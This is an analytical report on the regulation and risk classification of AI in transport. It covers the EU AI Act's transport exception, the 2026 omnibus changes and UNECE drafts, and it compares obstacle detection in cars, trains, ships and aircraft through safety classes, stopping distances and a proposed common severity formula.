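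The requirements are supposed to reach the maker through the transport laws. Articles 102 to 109 amend eight of them, on aviation security, farm vehicles, two- and three-wheeled vehicles, marine equipment, railways, the approval of motor vehicles, civil aviation and general vehicle safety. Each amendment adds much the same provision, that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes detailed rules under that law about AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has to meet an AI requirement only once the Commission has put it into a vehicle rule, and the authority that approves the car then checks that the requirement is met.

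The exception makes sense because transport authorities already approve vehicles, and without it a carmaker might have to satisfy both a vehicle authority and an AI authority about the same brake. But the requirements only have to be "taken into account", not met, and the transport laws set no deadline for this. The sentence also covers only the requirements for the system itself, not the provider's duties to run a quality management system and report serious incidents. EASA's 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI is an attempt to bring the requirements into aviation.

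The exception also applies unevenly. For shipping, Section B lists the law on marine equipment, such as radar, but no law on whole ships, so navigation software that does not count as marine equipment may escape the high-risk class. A 15-metre yacht comes under the law on recreational craft, which is in Section A, so learned collision avoidance would probably face the Act's full requirements on the yacht but might face none on a cargo ship. In aviation, the entry in Section B covers only drones and their equipment, although the amended aviation law also applies to AI in crewed aviation. Cableways are in Section A, which is why Ireland's rail regulator already has a role under the Act for them but not yet for trains.

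### A pedestrian detector, a traffic light and a roster

Three systems that a bus passenger might depend on in one journey show how differently the Act treats AI in transport:

| | Pedestrian detector in a vehicle | City's traffic-light controller | Rostering tool for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reason for the class | safety component of a regulated product | safety component in road traffic management | allocates tasks to workers |
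| High-risk? | yes | if an error could endanger people | if it uses drivers' behaviour or personal traits |
| How the requirements apply | through vehicle law | directly | directly |
| Starting date | 2 August 2028 for the class, none for the requirements | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The detector is high-risk because it triggers the emergency brake, which is a safety function, and because an authority has to approve the type of vehicle before sale. However, its maker must give evidence to the approval authority under vehicle rules, not under the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by ERTICO, a European association for intelligent transport, gives August 2028 as the date when the high-risk obligations take effect for vehicle safety components. Because of Article 2(2), little beyond the high-risk classification will apply to these components from that date.

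The traffic-light controller is harder to classify. Suppose a learned program adjusts the length of green phases to reduce queues, while a separate conventional unit prevents conflicting directions from getting green together. If the program can only choose among safe timings, its mistakes cause traffic jams, so it is probably not a safety component. If it also uses a camera to judge when the last pedestrian has left the crossing, a mistake could release the cars too early, so it probably is a safety component.

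One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, makes this less certain. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Taken literally, this would cover an optional pedestrian sensor but not a program that runs the whole junction. That can hardly be the aim, since the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission help page, justifies the category by the danger to people's lives. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway".

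A city that buys a model meant for forecasting traffic and uses it to control the pedestrian phase of its traffic lights becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and may have more duties than it expects. The original developer must then hand over documentation, disclose known ways the model fails, and give access for testing, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The Act covers rostering because it affects people's working lives, not because of road safety. A tool that fills shifts according to licences and legal rest periods is probably outside the high-risk class, but one that gives the best routes to drivers with the smoothest braking records is in it. The software company is the provider and the bus company is the deployer, so the bus company cannot leave the roster to the tool without competent oversight.

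A provider can declare that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. Providers of tools that profile people, such as the one with the braking records, cannot use this option. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if providers choose how to measure risk, some will engage in "risk hacking", adjusting the measurements until a system falls into a lower class.

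Of these three systems, the pedestrian detector is the most likely to kill somebody when it fails, yet it is the only one to which the Act's requirements do not apply directly. This makes some sense because vehicle authorities already examine emergency brakes, whereas perhaps nobody was checking the roster. But it is acceptable only if the vehicle rules include suitable requirements for learned components.

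The transport exception does not cover every AI system in a vehicle. A camera that infers whether a bus driver is angry counts as emotion recognition. An employer may use it only for medical or safety reasons, and it is then high-risk wherever it is installed, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. A camera that detects fatigue does not count, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

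### What the omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The main dates are now:

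| Provision | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's duty to consider the requirements in transport rules | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

A system already in use on its starting date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include a city's existing traffic lights, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

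The omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, convenience and the like. ERTICO reads this as a clear line between driver comfort and safety-critical controls, but the next paragraph of the law still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Lane assistance therefore remains a safety component even if the maker sells it as a comfort feature. The Commission's draft guidelines, published two months earlier, had already drawn almost the same line.

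For aviation, the omnibus extends the duty to take the Act's requirements into account to seven more articles of the civil aviation law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. It also moves machinery from Section A to Section B, which the title of the Commission's original proposal did not mention. A learned detector that stops a warehouse vehicle before it hits a worker would have had to meet the Act directly, but will now have to meet machinery rules.

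The Commission must write machinery requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, including quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus sets no date for the transport laws and says only that they will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products before sale, to check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements. The maker must agree a test plan with the authority for its sector and follow that sector's testing rules. A carmaker could therefore test a pedestrian detector against requirements that vehicle rules do not yet require it to meet.

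Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the omnibus only postponed them. That may be fair for the rostering tool, whose provider faces the same duties 16 months later, but it does not fit vehicles, where the Act has so far demanded very little.

### From "AI is software" to a UN list of risks

The UN's vehicle forum started from almost the opposite position. In February 2021, Russia proposed to treat AI as software (*Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles*, 2021, a record from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum). Software is a design feature of a vehicle, so on this view the forum should not write design requirements for AI. Russia's expert also said that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify, and suggested that audits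 of automated vehicles could deal with any risks.

The proposal is right that a car's danger does not depend on how engineers wrote its software. But if nobody could verify what an AI system does, that would be a reason to scrutinize its development more closely. CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, disputed the word "impossible" and pointed to statistical methods and black-box tests, which examine a system only through its inputs and outputs. Such tests work, within the limits of all failure-free testing. CLEPA was more concerned about individual cars that keep learning after sale, since two cars with the same approval could start to behave differently. The meeting ran out of time before settling the matter.

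UNECE reports that the forum's experts later agreed that AI in vehicles goes beyond driver assistance and automated driving. A 2023 draft of the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that makers validate AI systems before using them, and that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. UNECE's *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that a formal resolution was under consideration. The text the forum adopted was called "Considerations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Road Vehicles".

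Britain and Germany wanted something that approval authorities could use. In UNECE's *AI* (2025), they argued that makers were already presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, while the authorities and their testing bodies had no frame of reference for auditing how the makers had developed it. The British representative noted that UN rules on braking, steering, emergency braking and driver assistance require a functional safety assessment (UNECE lists six such rules), but that the UN had no framework for assessing AI within one. Both countries also doubted that regional AI laws covering all sectors would suit cars.

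In March 2025 the forum decided to set up an AI group to review existing standards and research and write a best-practice document. The EU supported this but insisted that the result should not prejudge whether countries later write binding requirements. A year later the group needed more time and narrower terms of reference. The Commission's representative questioned whether the new terms would still meet some countries' needs. Sweden accepted them but said that in the longer term somebody had to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

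### Does the UN draft assign risk classes?

The group's document covers AI "in regulated automotive safety systems". According to GlobalAutoRegs, its April 2026 draft defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems (neural networks) trained with machine learning. The drafts list driving uses, such as perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end models, and non-driving uses, such as assessing the driver and monitoring the occupants.

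They also list risks by life-cycle stage. An earlier catalogue, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, had 23 risks in five stages, from system specification to use on the road, and matched each with relevant passages in ISO/PAS 8800, the EU AI Act and other frameworks. For instance, somebody may tamper with the training data in the data stage, and real-world conditions may drift away from what the model learned in the operating stage. The June 2026 version of UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* adds seven risks that span the whole life cycle, including poor documentation and weak governance, and describes practices for managing them.

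The draft does not appear to assign risk classes. The May version has six "risk categories", according to GlobalAutoRegs, but these group risks by where they arise, not by how much harm they could do. The risk of too few tests, for example, would be listed the same way for a network that applies the brakes as for one that checks whether a passenger is wearing a seat belt. None of the published summaries of the April, May and June drafts mentions grading risks by severity. The terms of reference in UNECE's *AI informal group* call for uses, definitions, a literature review and guiding questions and answers, but not for classes.

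Later versions seem unlikely to add risk classes. In June 2026 the forum extended the group's mandate by a year, with a formal document due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). A July proposal would move the table of risks and practices to an annex and discuss recurring themes instead. Under the drafting guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the text should use conceptual language and avoid prescriptive guidance. A class that fixed how much evidence a maker must produce would be prescriptive.

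### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

The Netherlands presented a different idea at the group's meeting in Tokyo in late October 2026. Vehicle makers already need management systems for cybersecurity and software updates under UN Regulations 155 and 156, and for safety under the new rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Dutch would add a management system for AI, covering a company's data handling, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. The proposal would regulate the company's processes and set no technical requirements for the AI itself.

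Authorities audit the existing cybersecurity and update systems, and would presumably audit this one too. Auditors would then have a list of processes to inspect, which would answer the British and German complaint fairly directly.

The Dutch also want to avoid product-specific test procedures for AI and renewed approval of each model update. If every update needed renewed approval, a maker that retrains one network every month and uses it in ten approved vehicle types would need 120 approvals a year. But the Dutch position is hard to reconcile with the 2023 draft, which proposed resuming certification when an update significantly modifies a certified function. Even a company with excellent procedures may miss some of what retraining has changed. A sensible compromise would be to skip renewed approval only when the maker can show, on a fixed set of tests, that safety-critical behaviour has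 not become worse.

A management system also applies to the whole company, so it does not distinguish between a pedestrian detector and a seat-belt reminder. The maker would still need a class from ISO 26262 or a similar analysis to decide where its processes must be strictest.

### A class for AI or a class for the function?

There are good arguments for a risk class that applies to AI in every sector. The omnibus lists risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency, and a neural network can have these problems in a car or on a crane. A company that sells the same image-recognition network to makers of both could prepare one set of documents. A cross-sector law also covers systems that no transport regulator does, such as the roster. It can also set a date, whereas sector regulators may take many years to write rules.

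The main objection to a risk class for AI is that AI is a technique, which can be harmless in one use and deadly in another. The danger of a detector's error depends on the vehicle's speed, the number of people nearby and whether somebody can step in, all of which sector schemes measure. A single high-risk class discards most of that information. It also leaves out conventional software, however dangerous, such as MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes.

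Drawing the line by software technique also gives companies a reason to argue about which side they are on, a form of the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe. Under the ASIL table, a manufacturer gains nothing from such an argument because a steering fault has the same class whatever kind of software causes it.

It seems better for each sector to decide how dangerous a function is, and for common rules to set what additional evidence a learned function needs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, is consistent with this division, since it covers how well engineers can assure the AI and leaves out severity. The UN group's catalogue of risks could supply much of the content of the common rules. A detector at ASIL D might need evidence on all 23 risks, with independent checks, while a seat-belt reminder might need evidence on a few. The Act's own class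 is still useful for uses without a sector regulator.

The AI Act's transport exception would produce roughly this result if the Commission wrote the missing rules. A deadline like the one for machinery would make that more likely, but it could also force the Commission to write requirements before anyone has agreed how to test for them. That problem partly caused the delay to the Act itself.

Many of the EU's technical rules for cars are UN regulations, which the EU cannot rewrite alone. To put AI requirements into UN Regulation 185, for example, it would have to persuade other members of the forum, some of which prefer guidance. The EU could instead add its own requirements, an option it kept open in 2025, but carmakers would then have to produce separate evidence about the same neural network for Europe and Japan.

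## One function in four modes: testing a common classification

Letting each sector judge how dangerous a function is would work best if the sectors reached comparable answers. One way to check is to compare how their schemes classify the same function. Cars, trains, ships and aircraft all have to detect and avoid obstacles ahead, and one company could sell the camera software for all four.

In each of these cases, a neural network finds the obstacle and the vehicle acts without waiting for a person:

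- A car with a Level 3 feature drives at 120 km/h on a British motorway, with the 2024 Act fully in force, and comes up behind a stationary car. The person in the driving seat is watching a film.
- A driverless freight train runs at 120 km/h on an open line in the EU, and somebody is walking on the track.
- A container ship with nobody aboard crosses open water at 20 knots towards a small fishing boat. Its master is ashore.
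- An airliner with two pilots cruises at 830 km/h while another aircraft approaches head-on at the same speed.

| | Car | Train | Cargo ship | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme classifies | a hazard | how often the function may fail dangerously | nothing | the pilots' authority and, separately, the worst effect of a failure |
| Class | ASIL D | SIL 3 | none | AI Level 2A and assurance level A or B |
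| Human's role | fallback user | control-room staff | master ashore, who can override | pilots, who can override |
| Time for a person to step in | under 4 seconds | none | nearly 5 minutes | about 7 seconds |
| Safe state | standing still, preferably off the carriageway | standing still on the track | a fallback state chosen in advance, such as heading into the waves | none until it has landed |
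| Who answers | the authorised company, until a takeover request expires | usually the train operator | the master, at all times | the pilots |

The car's class depends on which obstacle the engineers consider. A tyre lying in the lane is rare (E2), so with fatal severity (S3) and nobody watching (C3) the scores add up to 8, or ASIL B. Slower traffic ahead is an everyday situation (E4), which raises the sum to 10, or ASIL D, and the hazard takes the stricter class. The ASIL covers only malfunctions. If everything works but the network fails to recognise an overturned lorry, the applicable standard is ISO 21448, which does not assign an ASIL.

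The SAE level does not classify this function. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels, a vehicle at any level may have crash avoidance, which is part of the driving system from Level 3 upwards. A Level 0 car with emergency braking and a Level 3 car could therefore contain the same detector.

For the train, the class comes from research, because the railway standards did not yet cover obstacle detection without a driver. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) allows a driverless freight train to wrongly report a clear track once in 10 million hours. The paper treats this as SIL 3 because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The German research project ATO-RISK also considered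 SIL 3 the strictest level necessary, and described conditions in which a lower level might be enough.

Since a single network could not meet that limit, Gleirscher and colleagues propose three independent pairs of detectors. Each pair combines a neural network with a conventional image-processing program, and the pair reports an obstacle if either detector finds one. They calculate that the rate of misses would be below the limit for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They leave out faster trains because nobody had published failure rates for camera systems at higher speeds.

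*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway uses, makes the gap look wider by comparing typical accuracy targets for AI models, 80 to 99 per cent, with the hourly limits of the SIL table. But accuracy is measured per image or per object, not per hour. To convert one into the other, engineers multiply the number of obstacles per hour by the share that the detector misses. If a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours, a detector that misses one in 100 fails dangerously every 100,000 hours. To meet the SIL 3 limit, it may miss only one in 10,000. On a fenced line where obstacles are a hundred times rarer, a detector that misses one in 100 would meet the limit.

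Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying hardware-style failure rates to software, since software fails because of its design, not at random. Testers can still estimate how often a fixed network misses obstacles like those in the test. Khlaaf proposes precisely defining the conditions in which an AI system will operate. Engineers also need that definition to collect a representative sample.

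The ship gets no class because the IMO code defines none. Its owner could still work out a SIL, but another owner might choose a different method.

If the airliner's network missed another aircraft, the two could collide and everyone on both could die, which points to assurance level A. The maker might argue for level B because controllers and conventional warning equipment also keep airliners apart. This case is hypothetical, since EASA currently accepts learned components at neither level. If the network only pointed out the other aircraft, it would be at AI Level 1, perhaps with an assurance level that EASA would accept.

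### Stopping distances and the time left for a person

A vehicle that brakes steadily at a m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs a distance d to stop:

d = v² / 2a

If the obstacle becomes visible at a distance D, a person who notices it immediately has this much time before the last moment to brake:

t = (D − d) / v

The decelerations below are round figures for hard braking. The distances at which the obstacle becomes visible are assumptions, except for the train's.

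| | Speed | Deceleration | Distance needed | Obstacle visible at | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 120 km/h | 7 m/s² | 79 m | 200 m | 3.6 seconds |
| Train | 120 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | 790 m | 240 m | none |
| Ship | 20 knots (37 km/h) | 0.02 m/s² | 2.6 km | 5.6 km | 4.7 minutes |
| Aircraft | 830 km/h each | cannot stop | 6.9 km | 10 km | 6.7 seconds |

An aircraft needs its speed to stay in the air, so it has to go around an obstacle. At a climb rate of 10 m/s, it takes 15 seconds to gain 150 metres. In that time, two aircraft approaching each other at a combined speed of 460 m/s close 6.9 km.

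The car and the train travel at the same speed, but the train needs ten times the distance to stop because its steel wheels grip poorly. In German field experiments reported by Tagiew and Balaji, train drivers saw a person by day at a median distance of 240 metres. If the driver brakes immediately at that distance, the train is still doing 100 km/h when it reaches the person. At night drivers saw people only within 60 metres, and the train would reach them at 115 km/h. To stop within 240 metres, the train would have to run at 66 km/h, and to stop within 60 metres, at 33 km/h.

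Accident records support this calculation. Tagiew and Balaji cite data from an unnamed European region for 2022 to 2024, according to which drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility and 12 per cent in all conditions. The 28 per cent figure is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 16 to 40), but even 40 per cent would give a car the worst controllability rating, C3. This also makes the human driver a weaker benchmark for AI. A detector that saw a person at 500 metres would do about twice as well as the driver, but the train would still hit the person at 73 km/h.

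In the car, 3.6 seconds is enough for somebody watching the road, since drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to intervene in the pooled takeover experiments. It does not help the person watching the film, who also gets no warning because the network has missed the stationary car.

The airliner's 6.7 seconds fall between the four seconds Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots and the more than ten seconds one of its test pilots needed in a simulator. The ship's master has nearly five minutes, and longer if the ship turns instead of stopping. The difficulty at sea is that the master may not know there is a fishing boat to avoid.

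If a common scheme lowered the class by one step for any vehicle that "a person can take over", the reduction would be justified for the ship if its alerts work, for the airliner only if its crew is well practised, and for the car only if the user happens to be looking. It would not be justified for the train, even with an alert driver at the front window.

### Why the scales do not line up

The same number means quite different things on different scales:

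| Scale | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels (cars) | the system drives, and a fallback user takes over on request | no person needed, within stated conditions |
| Grades of automation (trains) | no driver, but an attendant aboard | no staff needed aboard |
| IMO's 2018 degrees (ships) | people control the ship from elsewhere | the ship's own system decides |
| JARUS levels (drones) | supervised automation | management by exception |
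| EASA's AI levels (aircraft) | the person has limited authority or none | does not exist |

A degree 3 ship may have little or no automation, because somebody ashore steers it, while at SAE Level 3 the automated system drives the car. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes another scale for aviation, in which Level 4 is "fully automated" and Level 5 is "autonomous". Safety classes are also inconsistent. SIL 4 is the strictest class for railway equipment, while software assurance level 4 is the most lenient in air traffic control. The strictest letter is D for cars and A for aircraft.

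Automation levels transfer badly between modes, partly because each scale grew out of vehicles that already existed. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), the railway grades came long after the first metros with automatic driving. Engineers can still borrow vocabulary. The same paper describes a Chinese scheme that subdivides railway grades 3 and 4 using the SAE document's terms for the driving task and operational design domain. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reports that people in the field do not consider the levels from other modes directly transferable to vessels, because conditions at sea are so different. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023), which also tries to cover off-road vehicles, notes that the existing level definitions it reviews all concern driving on roads.

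Responsibility also shifts at different points. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) holds drivers fully responsible at SAE Levels 1 and 2, partly responsible at Level 3 and not responsible above that. British law will divide Level 3 by time: the company will be responsible until the takeover request expires, and the user after that. On railways, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) place the change between grades 2 and 3, where safety responsibility "shifts from train drivers to the system itself", which in practice means to a company. EASA leaves accountability with the people at the controls at Levels 1 and 2, and the IMO code always leaves it with the master.

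Severity scales also have different upper limits. The highest class in ISO 26262, S3, starts at injuries that one person may not survive, so a car crash that kills the driver and a coach crash that kills fifty passengers get the same rating. The EU's railway targets distinguish between accidents that typically kill one person and those that kill several. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) reports the view of experts at a 2023 meeting that railways might tolerate fewer flaws in AI than roads, because one crash or derailment could be far more severe. Gleirscher and colleagues allowed a more lenient limit for a freight train, so a single severity rating does not fit all trains.

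The people who serve as backup also differ. Anyone with an ordinary licence can be a car's fallback user, whereas airline pilots practise failures in simulators. A common scheme could give professionals a better rating, but it would need continuing checks that they still deserved it. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, studied Swedish train drivers' move from grade 1 to grade 2. Their work becomes supervision, which exposes them more to underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation, the change also raised the workload of traffic control staff, who are part of the backup too.

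Even if two modes used equivalent classes, different people would check the evidence. In the United States, a carmaker can work to ASIL D, certify the car itself and sell it before any authority has read the analysis. An aircraft maker must convince the authority before selling. A shipowner can choose which flag state does the checking, and a railway company can often appoint its own assessor, within limits. A common class would therefore standardise the amount of evidence required, but the scrutiny of that evidence would still vary between modes.

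A software update can also change the class. Suppose a maker improves a Level 2 lane-centring system until nobody has to watch it, and sends the update to cars already on the road. By Becker and colleagues' ratings, steering too little would go from ASIL B to D, but the cars would still have steering motors and power supplies chosen for B. In safety functions, updates from the maker are more likely to cause this kind of problem than AI code that rewrites itself in service. The International Transport Forum warns that such code may invalidate its own certification, but according to EASA and the ISO/IEC technical report, learning is expected to stop before use. For updates, the Forum sensibly suggests requiring a new certificate once a vehicle's hardware or software has changed beyond a set threshold, much as a driver needs a different licence for a different category of vehicle.

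### Three proposals that reach across modes

The simplest proposal is in the white paper for the US Department of Transportation, where Yu and colleagues sort AI components into three roles. Supporting components have nothing to do with the journey (for example, recommending music). Functional components help to complete the journey but do not concern safety (predicting traffic for the route). Safety-critical components directly affect safety (for example, detecting obstacles to avoid collisions).

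This classification takes minutes and works in any mode, but it puts all four vehicles in the same class. The airliner's limit at assurance level A is one failure in a billion hours, a hundred times stricter than the limit Gleirscher and colleagues set for the freight train. The roles don't reflect that difference, so they work better as a first filter to pick out the components that need a proper hazard analysis.

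The classes can mislead even as a filter, because a component's role depends on circumstances. Yu and colleagues list a stranded vehicle among the hazards of functional components. A route planner that sends an electric car with a low battery over a mountain pass in winter would be in the middle class, and its mistake could kill the occupants. They acknowledge that classifying a component's role does not show that the component is safe. They also leave open how to assess what a vehicle loses when it no longer has a human to deal with hazards, and this loss differs greatly among the four cases.

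*Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) defines three AI roles by their relationship to the person. The Advisor gives information without taking control, the Co-Pilot shares control of steering, braking or speed, and the Guardian takes full control to prevent an imminent collision. One system can switch between roles within a trip. If a driver ignores the Advisor's repeated alerts about a stationary car, the Co-Pilot slows the driver's vehicle, and then the Guardian makes an emergency stop. The roles are designed for cars, e-scooters and remotely operated vehicles, and the paper suggests extending them to areas such as healthcare robots.

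This classification describes a car driver's experience better than an automation level does, but it suits the other vehicles less well. A driverless train has nobody aboard to advise, so only the Guardian can respond to a pedestrian on the track. On a ship, a Guardian that overrides the master would conflict with the IMO code, which requires that people be able to override the navigation system. In aviation, MCAS on the 737 MAX behaved much like a Guardian, and people died when it acted on a false alarm.

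The amount of evidence required cannot depend on roles that change from minute to minute either. The maker builds the brakes and sensors once, and has to build them for the Guardian, the role with the most authority. Under EASA's rule, a system keeps the highest level it reaches in any task, which leads to the same result.

The evidence for the three roles is thin. Huang and colleagues surveyed 473 people online about e-scooters and found no statistically significant difference among the roles in how useful or satisfying people rated them. A survey of opinions cannot show whether a Guardian prevents crashes. Huang and colleagues say the framework still needs simulator and field tests, and they leave open who is liable when a Guardian's intervention causes harm.

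The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, deals mainly with road vehicles and expects only some of its lessons to apply to other modes. It does not propose a common scale. Its most useful idea for comparing modes is to sort vehicles by what they can still do after a fault. A fail-safe vehicle stops performing the function and moves to a safe condition. A fail-degraded vehicle continues with reduced performance, such as lower speed, and a fail-operational vehicle continues normally on its spare equipment.

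Sorting the vehicles by what they can do after a fault separates the four cases better than the roles do. If the train's cameras fail, it can stop on the track, where the signalling protects it from other trains. The car can stop too, though a motorway lane is a dangerous place to do so. The ship usually has to keep some control of its heading, so it needs at least a degraded mode. The airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. An engineer can use this sorting to see how much spare equipment each vehicle needs, which neither an automation level nor a severity rating shows directly. However, it only covers faults that the vehicle detects, so it leaves out cases such as a neural network overlooking a fishing boat.

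The Forum also compares approving an automated vehicle with licensing a driver. Checking the sensors corresponds to the eyesight test, simulation and closed-track trials to the theory test, and driving in traffic to the practical test. A period under human supervision could follow, like a learner's permit. The comparison also works for trains, ships and aircraft, whose operators are licensed too. It is weaker on what a passed test proves, because an examiner who sees a learner stop for one child can assume the learner would stop for a child in a different coat, but cannot assume that of a neural network. The Forum recognises part of this problem and wants authorities to vary and randomise the test scenarios so that makers cannot prepare for a known list.

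One argument at the Forum's meeting was that Level 3 should be banned. Either the person would drive, or the system would take full responsibility within its operational design domain and hand over control only when the person wanted to drive. The Forum considers this worth taking seriously because a disengaged person may judge the situation less well than the machine does. The car's 3.6 seconds support that for obstacles that appear suddenly. The argument is weaker for planned handovers, because under the UN lane-keeping rule the car keeps driving for at least ten seconds and then stops itself.

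A ban on asking a person for help would do harm if it applied to all four modes. At sea, it would waste several minutes in which the master could prevent a collision.

### Severity against human backup

Perhaps a common scheme could do without levels and ask only how many people an accident would kill and how good the human backup is. Let N be the number of people killed, b the share of the machine's misses that a person catches in time, and m the number of misses per hour that would otherwise end in a collision. Then:

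deaths per hour = m × (1 − b) × N

Suppose every vehicle has to stay below one death in 10 million hours of operation. The values of N and b below are judgements. Suppose also that the film-watching user and the control room catch no misses, the master ashore catches nine in ten, and the pilots catch half.

| | People killed (N) | Share caught (b) | Permitted misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | one in 10 million hours |
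| Train | 1 | 0 | one in 10 million hours |
| Ship | 5 | 0.9 | one in 5 million hours |
| Aircraft | 300 | 0.5 | one in 1.5 billion hours |

At first sight the common classification works quite well. The train's limit is the one that Gleirscher and colleagues use, and the aircraft's is close to the limit for assurance level A. The agreement is partly luck, because a different target would have shifted all four limits, but their order looks right. The classification also gives the ship a class, which it did not have before.

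The value of b depends on how the machine fails as much as on the person. The master catches nine misses in ten only if something draws attention to the fishing boat. If the software has not detected the boat, it will not raise an alert, so b drops to nearly zero and the limit becomes one miss in 50 million hours. In the car, b is high when the software detects roadworks it cannot handle and alerts the user, because most users will respond, but b is zero when it overlooks a stationary car. One vehicle therefore needs at least two ratings for the same function.

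Remote backup can also fail for many trains at once. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that at higher grades of automation, safety depends more heavily on software, sensing and communication. If an attack cuts the connection to a control room that supervises forty trains, all forty lose their backup at the same time, and a rating based on average conditions would not reflect that.

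N is no more stable, because it depends on what the vehicle hits. If the boat is a ferry with 1,000 people aboard, the ship's limit becomes one miss in a billion hours, even though the ship is the same. The drone rules deal with this by classifying the flight according to who is below. A ship could have one class in mid-ocean and another in a busy strait, but its designers would have to build it for the strait.

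N also gives every death the same weight. The International Transport Forum warns that a net figure can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, fewer drunk drivers might die while people who used to drive safely face a higher risk as passengers. The person on the railway track gets no benefit from the train, and a regulator might reasonably protect that person more strictly than somebody who chose to ride in it. SORA makes such a distinction by setting a target that excludes people who take part in the operation.

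The formula by itself doesn't account for how often obstacles appear, which matters for a driverless metro. If a collision could kill 200 people on board and nobody can step in, the formula allows one miss in two billion hours, which is stricter than the airliner's limit. Yet a metro behind platform doors may have no obstacle detector at all, because the track is normally clear. The formula can handle this only if engineers estimate that frequency and include it in m. They would then be rating exposure, severity and controllability, as in ISO 26262, but with a longer severity scale.

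The common target is also hard to defend. Britain has more than 30 million cars. If each drove itself for 300 hours a year and just met the limit, this function would kill about 900 people a year, more than half the number who now die on British roads. Fifty thousand cargo ships at sea for 6,000 hours a year would kill 30. A limit per kilometre or per passenger would rank the modes differently again, and without agreement on the unit, a shared table of classes would only hide the disagreement. *Advancing safety in transport through automation*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, asks the government to publish a comparison of risk across road, rail, sea and air in common units, possibly based on death rates averaged over several years.

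The scheme also doesn't rate false alarms. A train that stops for a shadow arrives late, but a car that brakes hard for one on a motorway may be hit from behind. That risk is why Uber built in the one-second pause that proved so harmful in Tempe. An airliner that climbs to avoid an aircraft that isn't there may climb towards a real one. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses and increases false alarms, so a class based on misses alone would encourage makers of all four vehicles to increase sensitivity, even though the effects of false alarms range from a delay to a collision.

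In the four examples, the two axes seem to indicate who answers for the function. Companies answer for the car and the train, where nobody can step in, and people answer for the ship and the aircraft, where somebody can. This holds only while the backup is as good as the class implies. When the software fails to detect the fishing boat and the master gets no alert, b falls to zero and the ship belongs in a stricter class, but the master remains just as responsible.
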